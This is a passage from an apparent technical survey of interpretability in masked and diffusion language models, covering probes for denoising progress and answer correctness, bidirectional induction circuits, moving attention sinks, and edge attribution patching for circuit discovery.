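$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} v_j = \frac{m}{n}\,v_{\text{mask}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{visible}} v_j$$

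The first term is proportional to the mask fraction, and the head writes it at every position. Catruna and Radoi did not show that their models use this particular method.

A probe can recover information that a model computes but doesn't use, so Catruna and Radoi also tested whether the mask fraction affects predictions. When they kept the words around a masked position fixed and added masks far away, the entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats (a nat is a unit of information). This is weak evidence on its own, because the extra masks also hide distant words that might have helped. To avoid this problem, they patched the component along the mask-rate direction from a heavily masked run into the same position in a lightly masked run, which hid no additional words. In all six models, entropy moved towards the heavily masked level, closing 13% to 88% of the gap and about 40% on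 average. A random change of the same size had little effect. They expected a partial effect from the patch, since later attention layers can recompute the mask fraction from the other positions.

Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, looked for the same signal in LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, and in Dream. The group, from Sapienza University of Rome, EPFL and NVIDIA, measured progress as the fraction of the answer already filled in:

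$$\tau = 1 - \frac{\text{masked positions in the answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

Their main probes were small five-layer networks that each received the vector from one position. In LLaDA, the probes reached an $R^2$ above 0.5 at every layer and did slightly better at masked positions than at filled ones. Dream showed a similar trend. Linear probes also predicted $\tau$ well in the early and middle layers of both models, but in the final layers they did no better than always guessing the average.

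To change the signal, Rulli and colleagues sorted the activations from many answers into 100 bins by progress and averaged each bin, which gave a mean vector $\mu_\tau$ for every layer. During generation they swapped the mean for the current stage with the mean for another stage $\hat\tau$:

$$\tilde h = h - \mu_\tau + \mu_{\hat\tau}$$

At layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream, a swap towards a later stage made the model more confident and lowered the entropy of its predictions, while a swap towards an earlier stage did the opposite. Random vectors of equal length had no consistent effect on confidence or entropy, and changed the output distribution about half as much as the swaps did.

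It is less clear that the swap changes only a clock. The averages cover masked and filled positions together, so they can be split into two parts:

$$\mu_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\mu_\tau^{\text{masked}} + \tau\,\mu_\tau^{\text{filled}}$$

Even if no single position carried information about progress, $\mu_\tau$ would still shift from the average vector for masked positions toward the average for filled ones as $\tau$ grew and more positions were filled. Swapping in a later mean therefore makes every position look more like a filled one, which could raise confidence by itself. This mixing might also partly explain the group's finding that a single direction often accounts for more than 90% of the variation among a layer's mean vectors. It doesn't affect the probes trained only on masked positions, so the evidence that individual positions carry the signal is stronger than the evidence about what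 the swap does. Computing separate means for masked and filled positions would help settle the swap's effect.

The intervention's effects on task scores also suggest that the mean vectors carry more than a count. LLaDA scored 84.3% on GSM8K without the intervention and between 81.0% and 84.1% with it. Dream fell from 68.8% to between 51.6% and 61.5% for most target stages, and to 23.1% when the target was the very end of denoising. In that last case, Dream often placed end-of-text markers near the start of the answer and then filled the rest with more of them. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the signal is entangled with which tokens are likely at each stage.

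Linear probes read progress best in the early and middle layers, but swaps that changed it had the strongest effects in the final layers. Swaps in early layers generally had about the same effect as random vectors, partly because the model repairs early changes. After a swap at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probe readings in the last layers were nearly back to normal, except for extreme targets. The layer with the best linear probe would therefore probably have been a poor place to intervene.

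Neither group studied a model like DiffusionGemma, which has no mask tokens to count. It would have to estimate how far denoising has progressed from the number of tokens that look wrong or from the self-conditioning vectors. It isn't known whether it computes such an estimate.

### When a probe reads the clock by mistake

A clock that is present at nearly every position creates two problems for anyone probing for something else. The simpler one arises when a researcher trains a probe on complete text and applies it to a half-masked canvas. If $\mu(r)$ is the average activation at mask rate $r$, moving from complete to half-masked text changes the average score by

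$$w \cdot \big(\mu(0.5) - \mu(0)\big)$$

Suppose a probe for medical text scores complete medical passages +2 and other complete passages −2, with a cut-off at zero. If masking half the tokens lowers every score by 5, the medical passages score −3 and the others −7. The probe then classifies every half-masked passage as non-medical, so its accuracy on a balanced set of them is 50%. Its AUC on that set is still 1, because the medical passages still score higher than the others. In an equal mixture of complete and half-masked passages, the AUC drops to 0.75 because half-masked medical passages (−3) score below complete non-medical ones (−2).

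In this example the concept is still readable and only the cut-off is wrong, so retraining $b$ for each mask rate would fix it. In practice, half the medical words may also be missing, and adjusting the probe cannot recover them.

A probe can also score well by reading only the fraction of tokens still masked, and the good scores make this problem harder to notice than the other. Suppose a researcher wants to detect refusals, and the sampler commits every token whose confidence passes some threshold. Refusals are formulaic, so by step 10 perhaps 30% of a refusal is still masked, compared with 60% of an ordinary answer. A probe trained at step 10 could separate the two perfectly from the mask fraction alone. At step 40, when every answer has few masks left, it would classify nearly all of them as refusals. Restricting the probe to visible positions doesn't help, because Catruna and Radoi could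 recover the mask fraction from those too.

To control for mask rate, researchers can match it across the classes. With existing texts, they can pair each positive example with a negative one and mask the same share of tokens in both. *ILRR* (2026), which presents a steering method, similarly masks a reference text to the same level as the model's partly finished answer before comparing the two. With answers that the model is generating, researchers can't set the mask rate directly, but they can compare positive and negative examples within narrow ranges of mask rate. They can check the matching by predicting the label from the mask fraction alone. If the AUC is well above 0.5, the classes aren't matched.

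Randomly masked text differs from a real canvas even when the masking rate is the same. Random masking hides words of all kinds, while a confidence-based sampler tends to fill in the easy ones first, such as punctuation. Rulli and colleagues caution that their measure of progress equates training and generation only in the share of masks. A probe meant for use during generation should therefore be tested on canvases from generation.

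### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

The most detailed probing study of the larger masked models is *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026), from a student research workshop at ACL 2026. It tests whether activations during denoising predict whether the finished answer will be correct. Chiu and Liu ran the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream for 128 steps and saved every layer's activations at seven of those steps (0, 1, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 127). They divided the answer into four equal regions, averaged the activations within each, compressed each average to 64 numbers, and trained a separate logistic regression for every combination of step, layer and region.

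The tasks were producing JSON to a given specification, solving grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), writing short Python programs (MBPP) and answering multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The AUC ranges below cover both models.

| Task | Questions | Answered correctly (LLaDA, Dream) | AUC at the first step | AUC late in denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 272 | 48.5%, 46.0% | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
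| GSM8K | 1,319 | 66.3%, 61.5% | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| MBPP | 257 | 40.9%, 44.4% | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 78.2%, 74.5% | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.53 to 0.58, slightly above 0.5 because the comparison picks the best of many layers and regions.

At the first step the answer is entirely masked, so a probe can only respond to the prompt. Chiu and Liu checked this with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model Dream was built from. A probe on Qwen's last prompt token predicted the diffusion models' success almost as well as probes on the diffusion models themselves on JSON (0.74), and about equally well on the other tasks. Using the probe after one step to choose the best of five random seeds for each JSON question improved the results by 0.0%. The early signal seems to reflect how hard the question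 is and to contain no information about how a particular attempt will go.

The later gains, 0.08 to 0.11 on the three tasks other than JSON, are the paper's central result. Chiu and Liu describe this accumulation as absent from "single-pass AR decoding", but they probed Qwen only before it had written anything, so the comparison isn't fair. By the last steps, LLaDA and Dream have almost completed their answers, and a probe may do better simply because most of the answer is already there. A fair comparison would probe Qwen a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through its answer.

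This study mostly controls for mask rate, since both samplers follow a fixed schedule and two answers at the same step have about the same number of masks. The control is weaker within each region because Dream fills in the most confident tokens anywhere on the canvas, so two answers with equal numbers of masks can have them in different quarters.

Answer length is a more obvious confound. The same kind of probe separated long answers from short ones on JSON with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, higher than for correctness. After Chiu and Liu matched lengths between correct and incorrect answers, the correctness AUC on JSON fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for LLaDA and from 0.84 to 0.75 for Dream. The MBPP scores didn't change, so length can't explain the whole signal. A classifier that used only surface features of the finished text, such as its length and format, did worse than the activation probes in seven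 of the eight comparisons.

The best layers differed between the models mainly on JSON. LLaDA's best probes were usually in layers 22 to 28 of 33, counting the embeddings as a layer, although MBPP was more variable. Dream's were in layers 15 to 25 of 29 for GSM8K, MBPP and ARC, close to the best layers in Qwen. On JSON, however, Dream's best layer was between 17 and 23 in the first 16 steps and between 4 and 7 from step 32 onwards. Chiu and Liu suggest that Dream keeps the organisation it inherited from Qwen for reasoning but uses lower layers for simple structural tasks. They acknowledge that this is a correlation across models that differ in other ways.

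Noise and length could also explain the move. JSON had only 272 examples, and each score could vary by up to 0.05 between test splits, enough to change which layer scores highest when several are close. Dream's scores on JSON also fell the most when Chiu and Liu chose the layer on data separate from the final test (0.035 on average). They also had the largest drop after length matching, so the low layers' scores may partly reflect length.

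Chiu and Liu then simulated a system that abandons an answer once the probe predicts with at least 80% confidence that the answer will be wrong. They report that this avoids 36% to 98% of wasted computation.

| | JSON | GSM8K | MBPP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA: steps avoided | 98.4% | 61.3% | 95.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA: probe accuracy | 73.5% | 73.5% | 66.5% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA: accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | 51.5% | 66.3% | 59.1% | 78.2% |
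| Dream: steps avoided | 96.7% | 36.0% | 97.8% | 61.4% |
| Dream: probe accuracy | 72.4% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| Dream: accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | 54.0% | 61.5% | 55.6% | 74.5% |

These savings only make sense as shares of the steps spent on answers that the probe predicts will fail, not as shares of all computation. LLaDA gets almost half the JSON tasks right, so avoiding 98.4% of all steps would mean abandoning nearly every correct answer, and then the probe could not be 73.5% accurate.

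The largest savings, on JSON and MBPP, come from stopping at or near the first step. At that point the probe's prediction depends mostly on the prompt, and a probe on an autoregressive model might work about as well. On ARC, the probe is barely more accurate than assuming every answer will be right. The simulation also used activations recorded from complete runs and left out the compute needed to run the probe. Still, at the same threshold, the probe was more accurate than rules based on the raw entropy or confidence of the model's predictions, on all four tasks and for both models.

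This study handled uneven signals by choosing the step and layer separately for each task. *HIVE* (2026), a method for detecting false answers from diffusion models, instead learns which combinations of step and layer to use.

### Moving probes from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

The researchers who moved the Jacobian lens between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma did the same with probes. They took 56 yes-or-no concepts from an existing benchmark, such as whether a text is clickbait. For each concept, they trained a logistic regression on Gemma 4's activations at the last token, using up to 1,024 examples for most concepts, and tested it on 256 other examples. They then applied each probe to DiffusionGemma without retraining, once with causal attention and once with bidirectional attention.

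The probes largely kept their accuracy in both modes. On one pair of clickbait examples, the Gemma-trained probe gave almost the same scores to both models' activations. As with the lens, the differences between the two models' activations had little effect on the results. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along $w$, so the rest of the activation can change a lot without changing the score. Steering directions also transferred, which suggests that at least some of the shared directions affect what DiffusionGemma writes.

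Probes trained and tested on DiffusionGemma in bidirectional mode scored somewhat higher than the others, possibly because of bidirectional attention. The last token can attend to the whole text in both modes, but in bidirectional mode the vectors at earlier positions also include information from the words that follow them, which gives the last token richer representations to draw on. DiffusionGemma has also had more training than Gemma 4, which could improve its activations regardless of attention. Comparing DiffusionGemma's two modes avoids this confound, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the extra training taught the model to denoise with bidirectional attention.

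The result is encouraging for anyone who already has probes for Gemma 4, but it comes from ordinary text. During generation, many tokens on DiffusionGemma's canvas are random, and a probe trained on clean text could fail there, as it could on a half-masked canvas in LLaDA. Testing the same 56 probes on passages with known shares of random tokens would show how quickly their accuracy falls as the share rises.

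## Do induction heads and attention sinks survive without causal attention?

A probe can show that a vector contains certain information, but not how it got there. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Autoregressive models have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. Both also occur in masked diffusion models, but induction there uses a different circuit and can copy from later text as well as earlier text, and the sinks often move between denoising steps.

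### Induction under causal attention

Suppose a text contains "red lamp" and, much later, "red" again. An autoregressive model with induction heads will favour "lamp" as the next word, even if the text is otherwise random. This is a basic form of in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

To describe the circuit, we need a little more detail about attention. Each head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the residual vector at every position. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the head's output at $i$, are

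$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. Induction takes two heads in different layers:

1. At "lamp", a previous-token head attends one position to the left and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding word is "red".
2. At the second "red", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose preceding word is "red". That leads it to "lamp", and its output raises the logit for "lamp".

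Causal attention limits both steps. The vector at "lamp" cannot contain information about later words, so a match can use only the words before "lamp", and the head can copy only from a position to the left. The query is easy to form because the model predicts the next word at the second "red", where the input is the word to be matched.

LLaDA predicts a masked word at that word's own position. The input there is only a mask, so the induction head has nothing to match.

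### Induction at a masked position

Catruna and Radoi, whose small models also supplied the mask-fraction probe, studied how a diffusion model gets around this. They trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with one, two or three attention layers and no MLPs. The two kinds shared the same architecture, data and training recipe, and differed only in training objective and whether attention was causal.

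The test text was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again, so copying was the only way to predict a token well. In the forward test the masked tokens were in the second copy. In the reverse test they were in the first, with the source to their right. The score was the average gain in log probability from the repetition:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{repeated text}) - \log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{unrepeated text})\big]$$

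The autoregressive models read the same sequences without masks and predicted each scored token from the text to its left.

One-layer models of both kinds scored close to zero, as one would expect if induction needs two steps in sequence. The deeper models acquired it abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, the diffusion models somewhat earlier than the autoregressive ones. These are the results for two layers, with the last column converting nats into a factor:

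| Model and test | Score (nats) | Probability of the correct token rises about |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, source to the left | 4.13 | 62-fold |
| Diffusion, source to the right | 4.07 | 59-fold |
| Autoregressive | 3.46 | 32-fold |
| Diffusion, only left neighbours visible | 2.23 | 9-fold |
| Diffusion, neighbours on both sides visible | 4.39 | 81-fold |

The last two rows come from a separate test that controlled which of the four tokens on each side of the mask were visible and kept the total number of masks the same. When only the tokens on the left were visible, the diffusion model did clearly worse than the autoregressive one. Its advantage in the ordinary test therefore comes from having a second side to match, as Catruna and Radoi conclude, and not from using either side better.

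They don't explain why one-sided induction is weaker. It may be because the diffusion model had fewer predictions to learn from. Its loss covers only masked tokens, which averaged a little over a third of the text under the masking schedule, while the autoregressive model learned from every token. The diffusion model also had to divide the same 16 heads per layer between two directions.

The circuit has two branches. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes each position's left neighbour into the residual stream, and a next-token head writes the right neighbour, including at the masks. In the second layer, some induction heads match on the left neighbour and others on the right. Both groups attend from the mask to the source of the answer and copy it.

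Catruna and Radoi tested this by ablation, replacing one head's output with its average over unrepeated text. They used versions of the models with the normalisation layers removed, which makes the contributions of different heads additive. These versions of the three two-layer models had forward scores of 3.54 to 3.88 nats. Ablating the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.07 to 2.47 nats, and ablating the next-token head lowered it by 1.62 to 2.11 nats. The other first-layer heads mattered much less. In all three models, the two drops add up to more than the forward score, which is possible because both ablations disrupt the same copying step. The four induction heads in each model's second layer put 25% to 56% of the mask's attention on the source, compared with about 3% for the next-highest head.

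Catruna and Radoi used the weights to find where the masked position gets its query. They split the pre-softmax attention score between the mask and the source into contributions from each pair of earlier components. The largest contribution, 2.7 to 8.3 logits, always came from the same first-layer head acting at both ends, and no other pair reached 2.4. The earlier head has to supply the query as well as the key, whereas in the autoregressive circuit it mainly needs to supply the key, so bidirectional induction is more than the autoregressive circuit plus its mirror image.

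Dream may be a partial exception. It predicts a masked word from the vector one position to the left, so if that position holds a visible word, the query could come from that word's embedding, as it does in an autoregressive model. The induction heads Dream inherited from Qwen might then keep working with little change. Catruna and Radoi's models predict each masked word from the vector at its own position, so their results don't show whether this happens.

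### A prompt with two answers

If the two branches are separate, a prompt should be able to set them against each other. Catruna and Radoi built prompts of this kind from random tokens. With ordinary words, one might look like this:

> red lamp seven … cloud fork tree … red □ tree

In "red [MASK] tree", the mask has the same left neighbour as "lamp" in the first phrase and the same right neighbour as "fork" in the second. In the first layer, the previous-token head records "red" at both "lamp" and the mask, while the next-token head records "tree" at both "fork" and the mask. In the second layer, the heads that match left neighbours attend from the mask to "lamp", and those that match right neighbours attend to "fork". Each group raises the logit of the word it attends to.

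The two answers were nearly tied, as expected. Across six models with two or three layers, the log probability of the left-supported answer minus that of the right-supported answer was between −0.01 and 0.32 nats, so the left-supported answer was at most about 1.4 times as likely. When both phrases supported the same answer, it led by 2.1 to 2.8 nats, making it about 8 to 16 times as likely as the other. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards "fork" in the example's terms, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards "lamp". An autoregressive model reading up to the last "red" could use only the left match.

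The circuit also includes weaker first-layer heads that attend two positions away, and their information sharpens the match. The score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side, and 4.29 with two on each side. Further matches added almost nothing.

Induction survived even when 90% of the text was masked, as long as the two nearest tokens on each side stayed visible. When the nearby tokens were masked, the score fell to about 0.5. When denoising starts from a fully masked canvas, most positions have only masks around them, so a circuit like this one could contribute little until the sampler had filled in some neighbouring words. A researcher who looked for induction only at the first step could wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

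These are very small models on an artificial task. LLaDA and Dream have around thirty layers, each with an MLP, and nobody has shown that this circuit underlies their in-context learning. Catruna and Radoi also warn that a model trained on random-token noise may not learn the same circuit. That applies to DiffusionGemma, where a corrupted position holds a misleading word instead of a mask. The next section covers circuit discovery in 7-billion-parameter models, which uses different methods.

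### Why the first token attracts attention

The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 at every position, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to what it does. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the usual explanation that the first token becomes a convenient place for this unneeded weight because, under causal attention, it is the only token that every position can attend to.

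Sending weight to a sink does little harm if the sink's value vector is small. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, derive this from the triangle inequality:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j A_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

An attention sink can nearly turn a head off, because when most of the attention weight falls on tokens with small value vectors, the head adds little to the residual stream.

In this explanation, only the choice of the first token as the sink depends on causal attention. A model with bidirectional attention still has to put spare attention weight somewhere, but no position is an obvious choice because every position is visible to every other.

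### Sinks that move

*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with the autoregressive models Llama and Qwen. In the autoregressive models, the beginning-of-text token received a very large share of attention in most layers. In the diffusion models, the high-attention positions received less in total, were spread over the text, and changed between layers and denoising steps. Dai and colleagues call this "attention floating". On one question that required combining facts from several articles, the main high-attention position in LLaDA's first layer was around position 17 until step 14, then 34, and reached 46 after step 26. In the last layer, attention concentrated on fewer, different positions.

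Other groups also found that sinks move. Myrzakhan and colleagues averaged the sink positions at each step, weighted by the attention each sink received, and measured the variance of this average over the run. The variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. *DAWN* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, also reports sinks that shift between steps and fall mostly on punctuation and special tokens.

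Some of this contrast follows from how the models compute attention. An autoregressive model computes each position's attention weights once, so generating another token adds one row to the attention matrix and leaves the others unchanged. A sink that receives high attention in most existing rows can therefore hardly move. LLaDA recomputes every row at every step, so its sinks can move. If a sink is on a mask, it has to change when the sampler fills that position, even if only by becoming a sink on a different token.

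But attention sinks don't always move when attention is bidirectional. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) included MMaDA, a bidirectional model of text and images trained from LLaDA. Most of MMaDA's layers had no clear sinks, and the sinks it did have mostly stayed in place.

The studies disagree about which way attention sinks move and, more sharply, about which tokens become sinks. Rulli and colleagues saw Dream's sinks start at the rightmost mask and move left, which they attribute to the model's autoregressive origin, while Myrzakhan and colleagues report that sinks in diffusion models generally drift from earlier to later positions. Both could be right, because Rulli and colleagues saw the leftward movement in individual heads, especially in early layers, while Myrzakhan and colleagues summed attention over all heads and layers. Mask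 tokens made up 37% of LLaDA's sinks for Rulli and colleagues, but only 2% of the high-attention tokens counted by Dai and colleagues, who found mostly line breaks and end-of-text markers. Dai and colleagues averaged over heads before looking for high-attention positions, which could hide a sink that only a few heads use. The two groups also used different prompts.

### Removing sinks, and adding one

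To find out whether the models need their sinks, Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to them during generation. In each head they identified the strongest sinks at one denoising step and set the attention to those positions to zero at the next. These are the shares of GSM8K problems solved:

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
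| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Rulli and colleagues write that blocking one sink lowers the diffusion models' performance by less than 1%, although Dream loses three percentage points here. By either figure, the drop is much smaller than Llama's. They suggest that bidirectional attention offers alternative routes, and that the sampler avoids damage by delaying tokens the model has become less confident about.

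However, blocking one sink is a much bigger change in Llama, which usually has one dominant sink, than in the diffusion models, which spread their attention over several. The softmax redistributes the blocked weight over the remaining tokens. If a sink held a share $a$ of a head's attention, every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.8$, the head's output from the other tokens becomes five times as large, but with $a = 0.3$ it grows by only about 40%. Rulli and colleagues also chose Llama's sinks using only the last token's attention, not the full attention map. Blocking equal shares of attention in all the models would be a fairer test. LLaDA's drop to 0.55 with ten sinks blocked suggests that it depends on sinks to some extent.

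Zhang and colleagues gave diffusion models a permanent sink. They added a token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself, and trained models with and without it. The extra token raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 5.1 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model converted from Qwen2.5, and by 5.5 points for one of the same size trained from scratch. The gain for a converted 1.5-billion-parameter model was only 1.5 points, so it isn't clear that an 8-billion-parameter model would benefit. Forcing the extra token's value vector to zero, which stops it from passing on any content, worked about as well in the smaller converted model. This supports the off-switch explanation.

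Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that moving sinks are a workaround, at least in small diffusion models, for having no reliable place for spare attention. Replacing them with a fixed sink helped, which it shouldn't have if the movement were a strength.

### Do floating sinks explain the gains from retrieved text?

Dai and colleagues disagree, arguing that floating attention lets diffusion models attend to relevant material wherever it appears in a prompt, while autoregressive models remain tied to the first token. Their main evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. They averaged accuracy and F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) over five question-answering datasets. Retrieval raised LLaDA's average from 22.52 to 48.20 and Llama's from 28.89 to 36.25.

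LLaDA and Llama also differ in training data, training objective, how they generate answers and how much they know without retrieval, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Dream and Qwen are a better pair because Dream began as a Qwen model. Dream gained 13.23 points from retrieval and Qwen gained 9.64, a difference of only 3.6, and more than half of that difference comes from Dream's lower score without retrieval. Dream's attention also floats, so if floating were enough to produce LLaDA's gain, we would expect Dream to gain much more.

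LLaDA's large gain may not be robust either. Kim and Ye (2026), in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models*, tested plain retrieval on the same five datasets as a baseline for their own method. They report exact match instead of accuracy. Averaging their scores in the same way gives this comparison:

| | Dai and colleagues: without → with retrieval | Gain | Kim and Ye: without → with retrieval | Gain |
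|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 22.5 → 48.2 | 25.7 | 18.3 → 24.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 28.9 → 36.3 | 7.4 | 31.3 → 37.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 28.1 → 37.7 | 9.6 | 27.3 → 36.9 | 9.6 |

The two studies agree fairly well on autoregressive models, but LLaDA's advantage doesn't appear in Kim and Ye's experiment. There, retrieval lowered LLaDA's scores on two datasets, with exact matches on HotpotQA dropping from 15.7% to 6.5%. The choice of metric can't explain the discrepancy, because LLaDA's average F1 with retrieval also differed, at 52.1 in one study and 30.4 in the other. Differences in sampling settings are a more likely cause. These settings had very large effects on LLaDA's GSM8K score in Nie and colleagues' tests, so they could easily outweigh any effect of attention patterns.

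Dai and colleagues also moved the passage containing the answer to different places among irrelevant ones, and the diffusion models' accuracy varied less than the autoregressive models' did. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found strong position effects in LLaDA and Dream when the models had to infer a rule from 10 relevant examples placed among 40 irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the relevant examples were next to the masked answer, and it fell steadily as they moved away. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the masked question, the best position for the examples moved with it. Finding a fact in a passage may be less sensitive to distance than inferring a rule, but the result shows that floating sinks don't guarantee that a model uses all parts of its prompt equally.

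Dai and colleagues did not change the attention pattern and then measure the gain from retrieval. Zhang and colleagues' models would allow such a test, because they come in versions with and without a fixed sink. If a floating sink helps a model use its prompt, fixing the sink should reduce the benefit of retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but their benchmarks include RACE, a reading-comprehension test. The fixed sink raised the RACE score from 31.3 to 33.8 in the smaller converted model and left it almost unchanged in the larger one, so there is no sign so far that fixing the sink harms the use of context.

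### What an attention weight leaves out

Dai and colleagues' argument also assumes that attention weight measures influence. They traced information through the network by mixing a fixed share for the residual stream into each layer's attention matrix, then multiplying the matrices of successive layers. In LLaDA, the resulting flow shifted to whichever passage contained the answer, while in Llama it stayed on the beginning-of-text token wherever that passage was. But retrieval raised Llama's accuracy on one of the datasets, Natural Questions, from 15.7% to 35.9%, so Llama was clearly using the passages, through attention weights that look negligible by this measure.

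The calculation omits the value vectors, which differ most where attention is highest. Zhang and colleagues measured an average value length of 2.36 for LLaDA's sink tokens and 7.60 for its other tokens. By those averages, an ordinary token with 20% of a head's attention adds a longer vector to the output ($0.2 \times 7.60 = 1.52$) than a sink with 50% ($0.5 \times 2.36 = 1.18$). The length of that vector doesn't measure the token's influence either, since later layers may not use it or may cancel it.

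Piskorz and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much the answer's logit changes when an input changes slightly, because they at least take the rest of the network into account. They found that influence was spread more evenly over the prompt in LLaDA and Dream than in the autoregressive models, especially in the base versions, which gives some support to Dai and colleagues' general picture. But the gradients were also high for examples at the far end of the prompt, where relevant examples had helped accuracy least. Removing information altogether can have a different effect from the slight change that a gradient measures.

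The most direct check is to block particular attention links and see what the model can still do. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this in LLaDA's first layer, using statements that link a subject to an object through a relation, such as "The capital of France is □". They first masked the subject too, which removed most of the model's ability to give the answer. They then restored the first layer's attention output at the subject's position from a run with the subject visible, and this recovered 23.8% of the lost probability. Repeating the test with restricted attention showed which links were responsible:

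| What the subject's tokens could attend to | Share of the full effect that remained |
|---|---|
| everything except sinks | 79% |
| only the words of the relation ("capital of") | 84% |
| only the subject's own words | 21% |
| only masks | 0% |

The standard errors are about a quarter of the two largest effects, so 79% and 84% are indistinguishable, and the loss from removing the sinks could be zero. More importantly, the subject's position receives the wording of the relation, and the MLPs in the next eight layers then use the subject and relation together to retrieve the fact. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the object visible, the same process occurred at the object's position.

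Much as in the first half of Catruna and Radoi's circuit, early attention in this 8-billion-parameter model writes the surrounding words into a position, and later components use them for a lookup. The result also shows that a model can perform a task largely without links to sinks. But the test covers only the first layer and simple facts, and Rulli and colleagues found LLaDA's strongest sinks in its deeper layers.

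## How is a circuit traced across denoising steps, and what does conversion from an autoregressive model change?

Catruna and Radoi could examine the heads of their small models one at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model has too many parts for that, so researchers score its connections automatically and keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. The usual scoring methods compare two runs of the network. A diffusion model runs the same network many times for one answer, so researchers also have to decide which runs to compare and how to combine the results.

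### Patching one connection

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts. An autoregressive model should continue the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", with "are" and the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". A suitable measure of this behaviour is $M = p(\text{are}) - p(\text{is})$.

Because every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the input to each component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in this sum is an edge from an earlier component to $v$. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but, only in $v$'s input, replaces $u$'s output $z_u$ with the output $z'_u$ from the corrupted run. If $M$ drops sharply, that edge carried information about whether the subject was "key" or "keys".

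Patching needs a separate run for every edge. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. Counted the same way, LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.6 million edges.

### Scoring every connection at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. With the loss $L = -M$, the score of an edge is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

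Here $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two outputs assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the estimate is too low when the loss is flat at the clean prompt, even if the edge matters.

Suppose an edge carries a single number $x$, which is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the probability of the right answer is $\sigma(x)$. Patching the edge would lower that probability from $\sigma(4) = 0.98$ to $\sigma(0) = 0.50$, a drop of 0.48. But the slope of $\sigma$ at 4 is only 0.018, so EAP estimates a drop of $4 \times 0.018 = 0.07$.

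Hanna and colleagues' fix, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted prompt, $x'$, and those of the clean prompt, $x$:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

If the edge's value changes proportionally along this line, five points give an average slope of 0.097 and an estimated effect of 0.39, much closer to 0.48. Researchers then add up each edge's scores over positions to get one score for the whole text, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes.

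A high score is only an estimate, so Hanna and colleagues test whether a circuit is faithful. They patch every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value and check how much of the original behaviour remains. On GPT-2 small, they looked for circuits that kept at least 85% of the behaviour with 1–2% of the edges.

### One network, many steps

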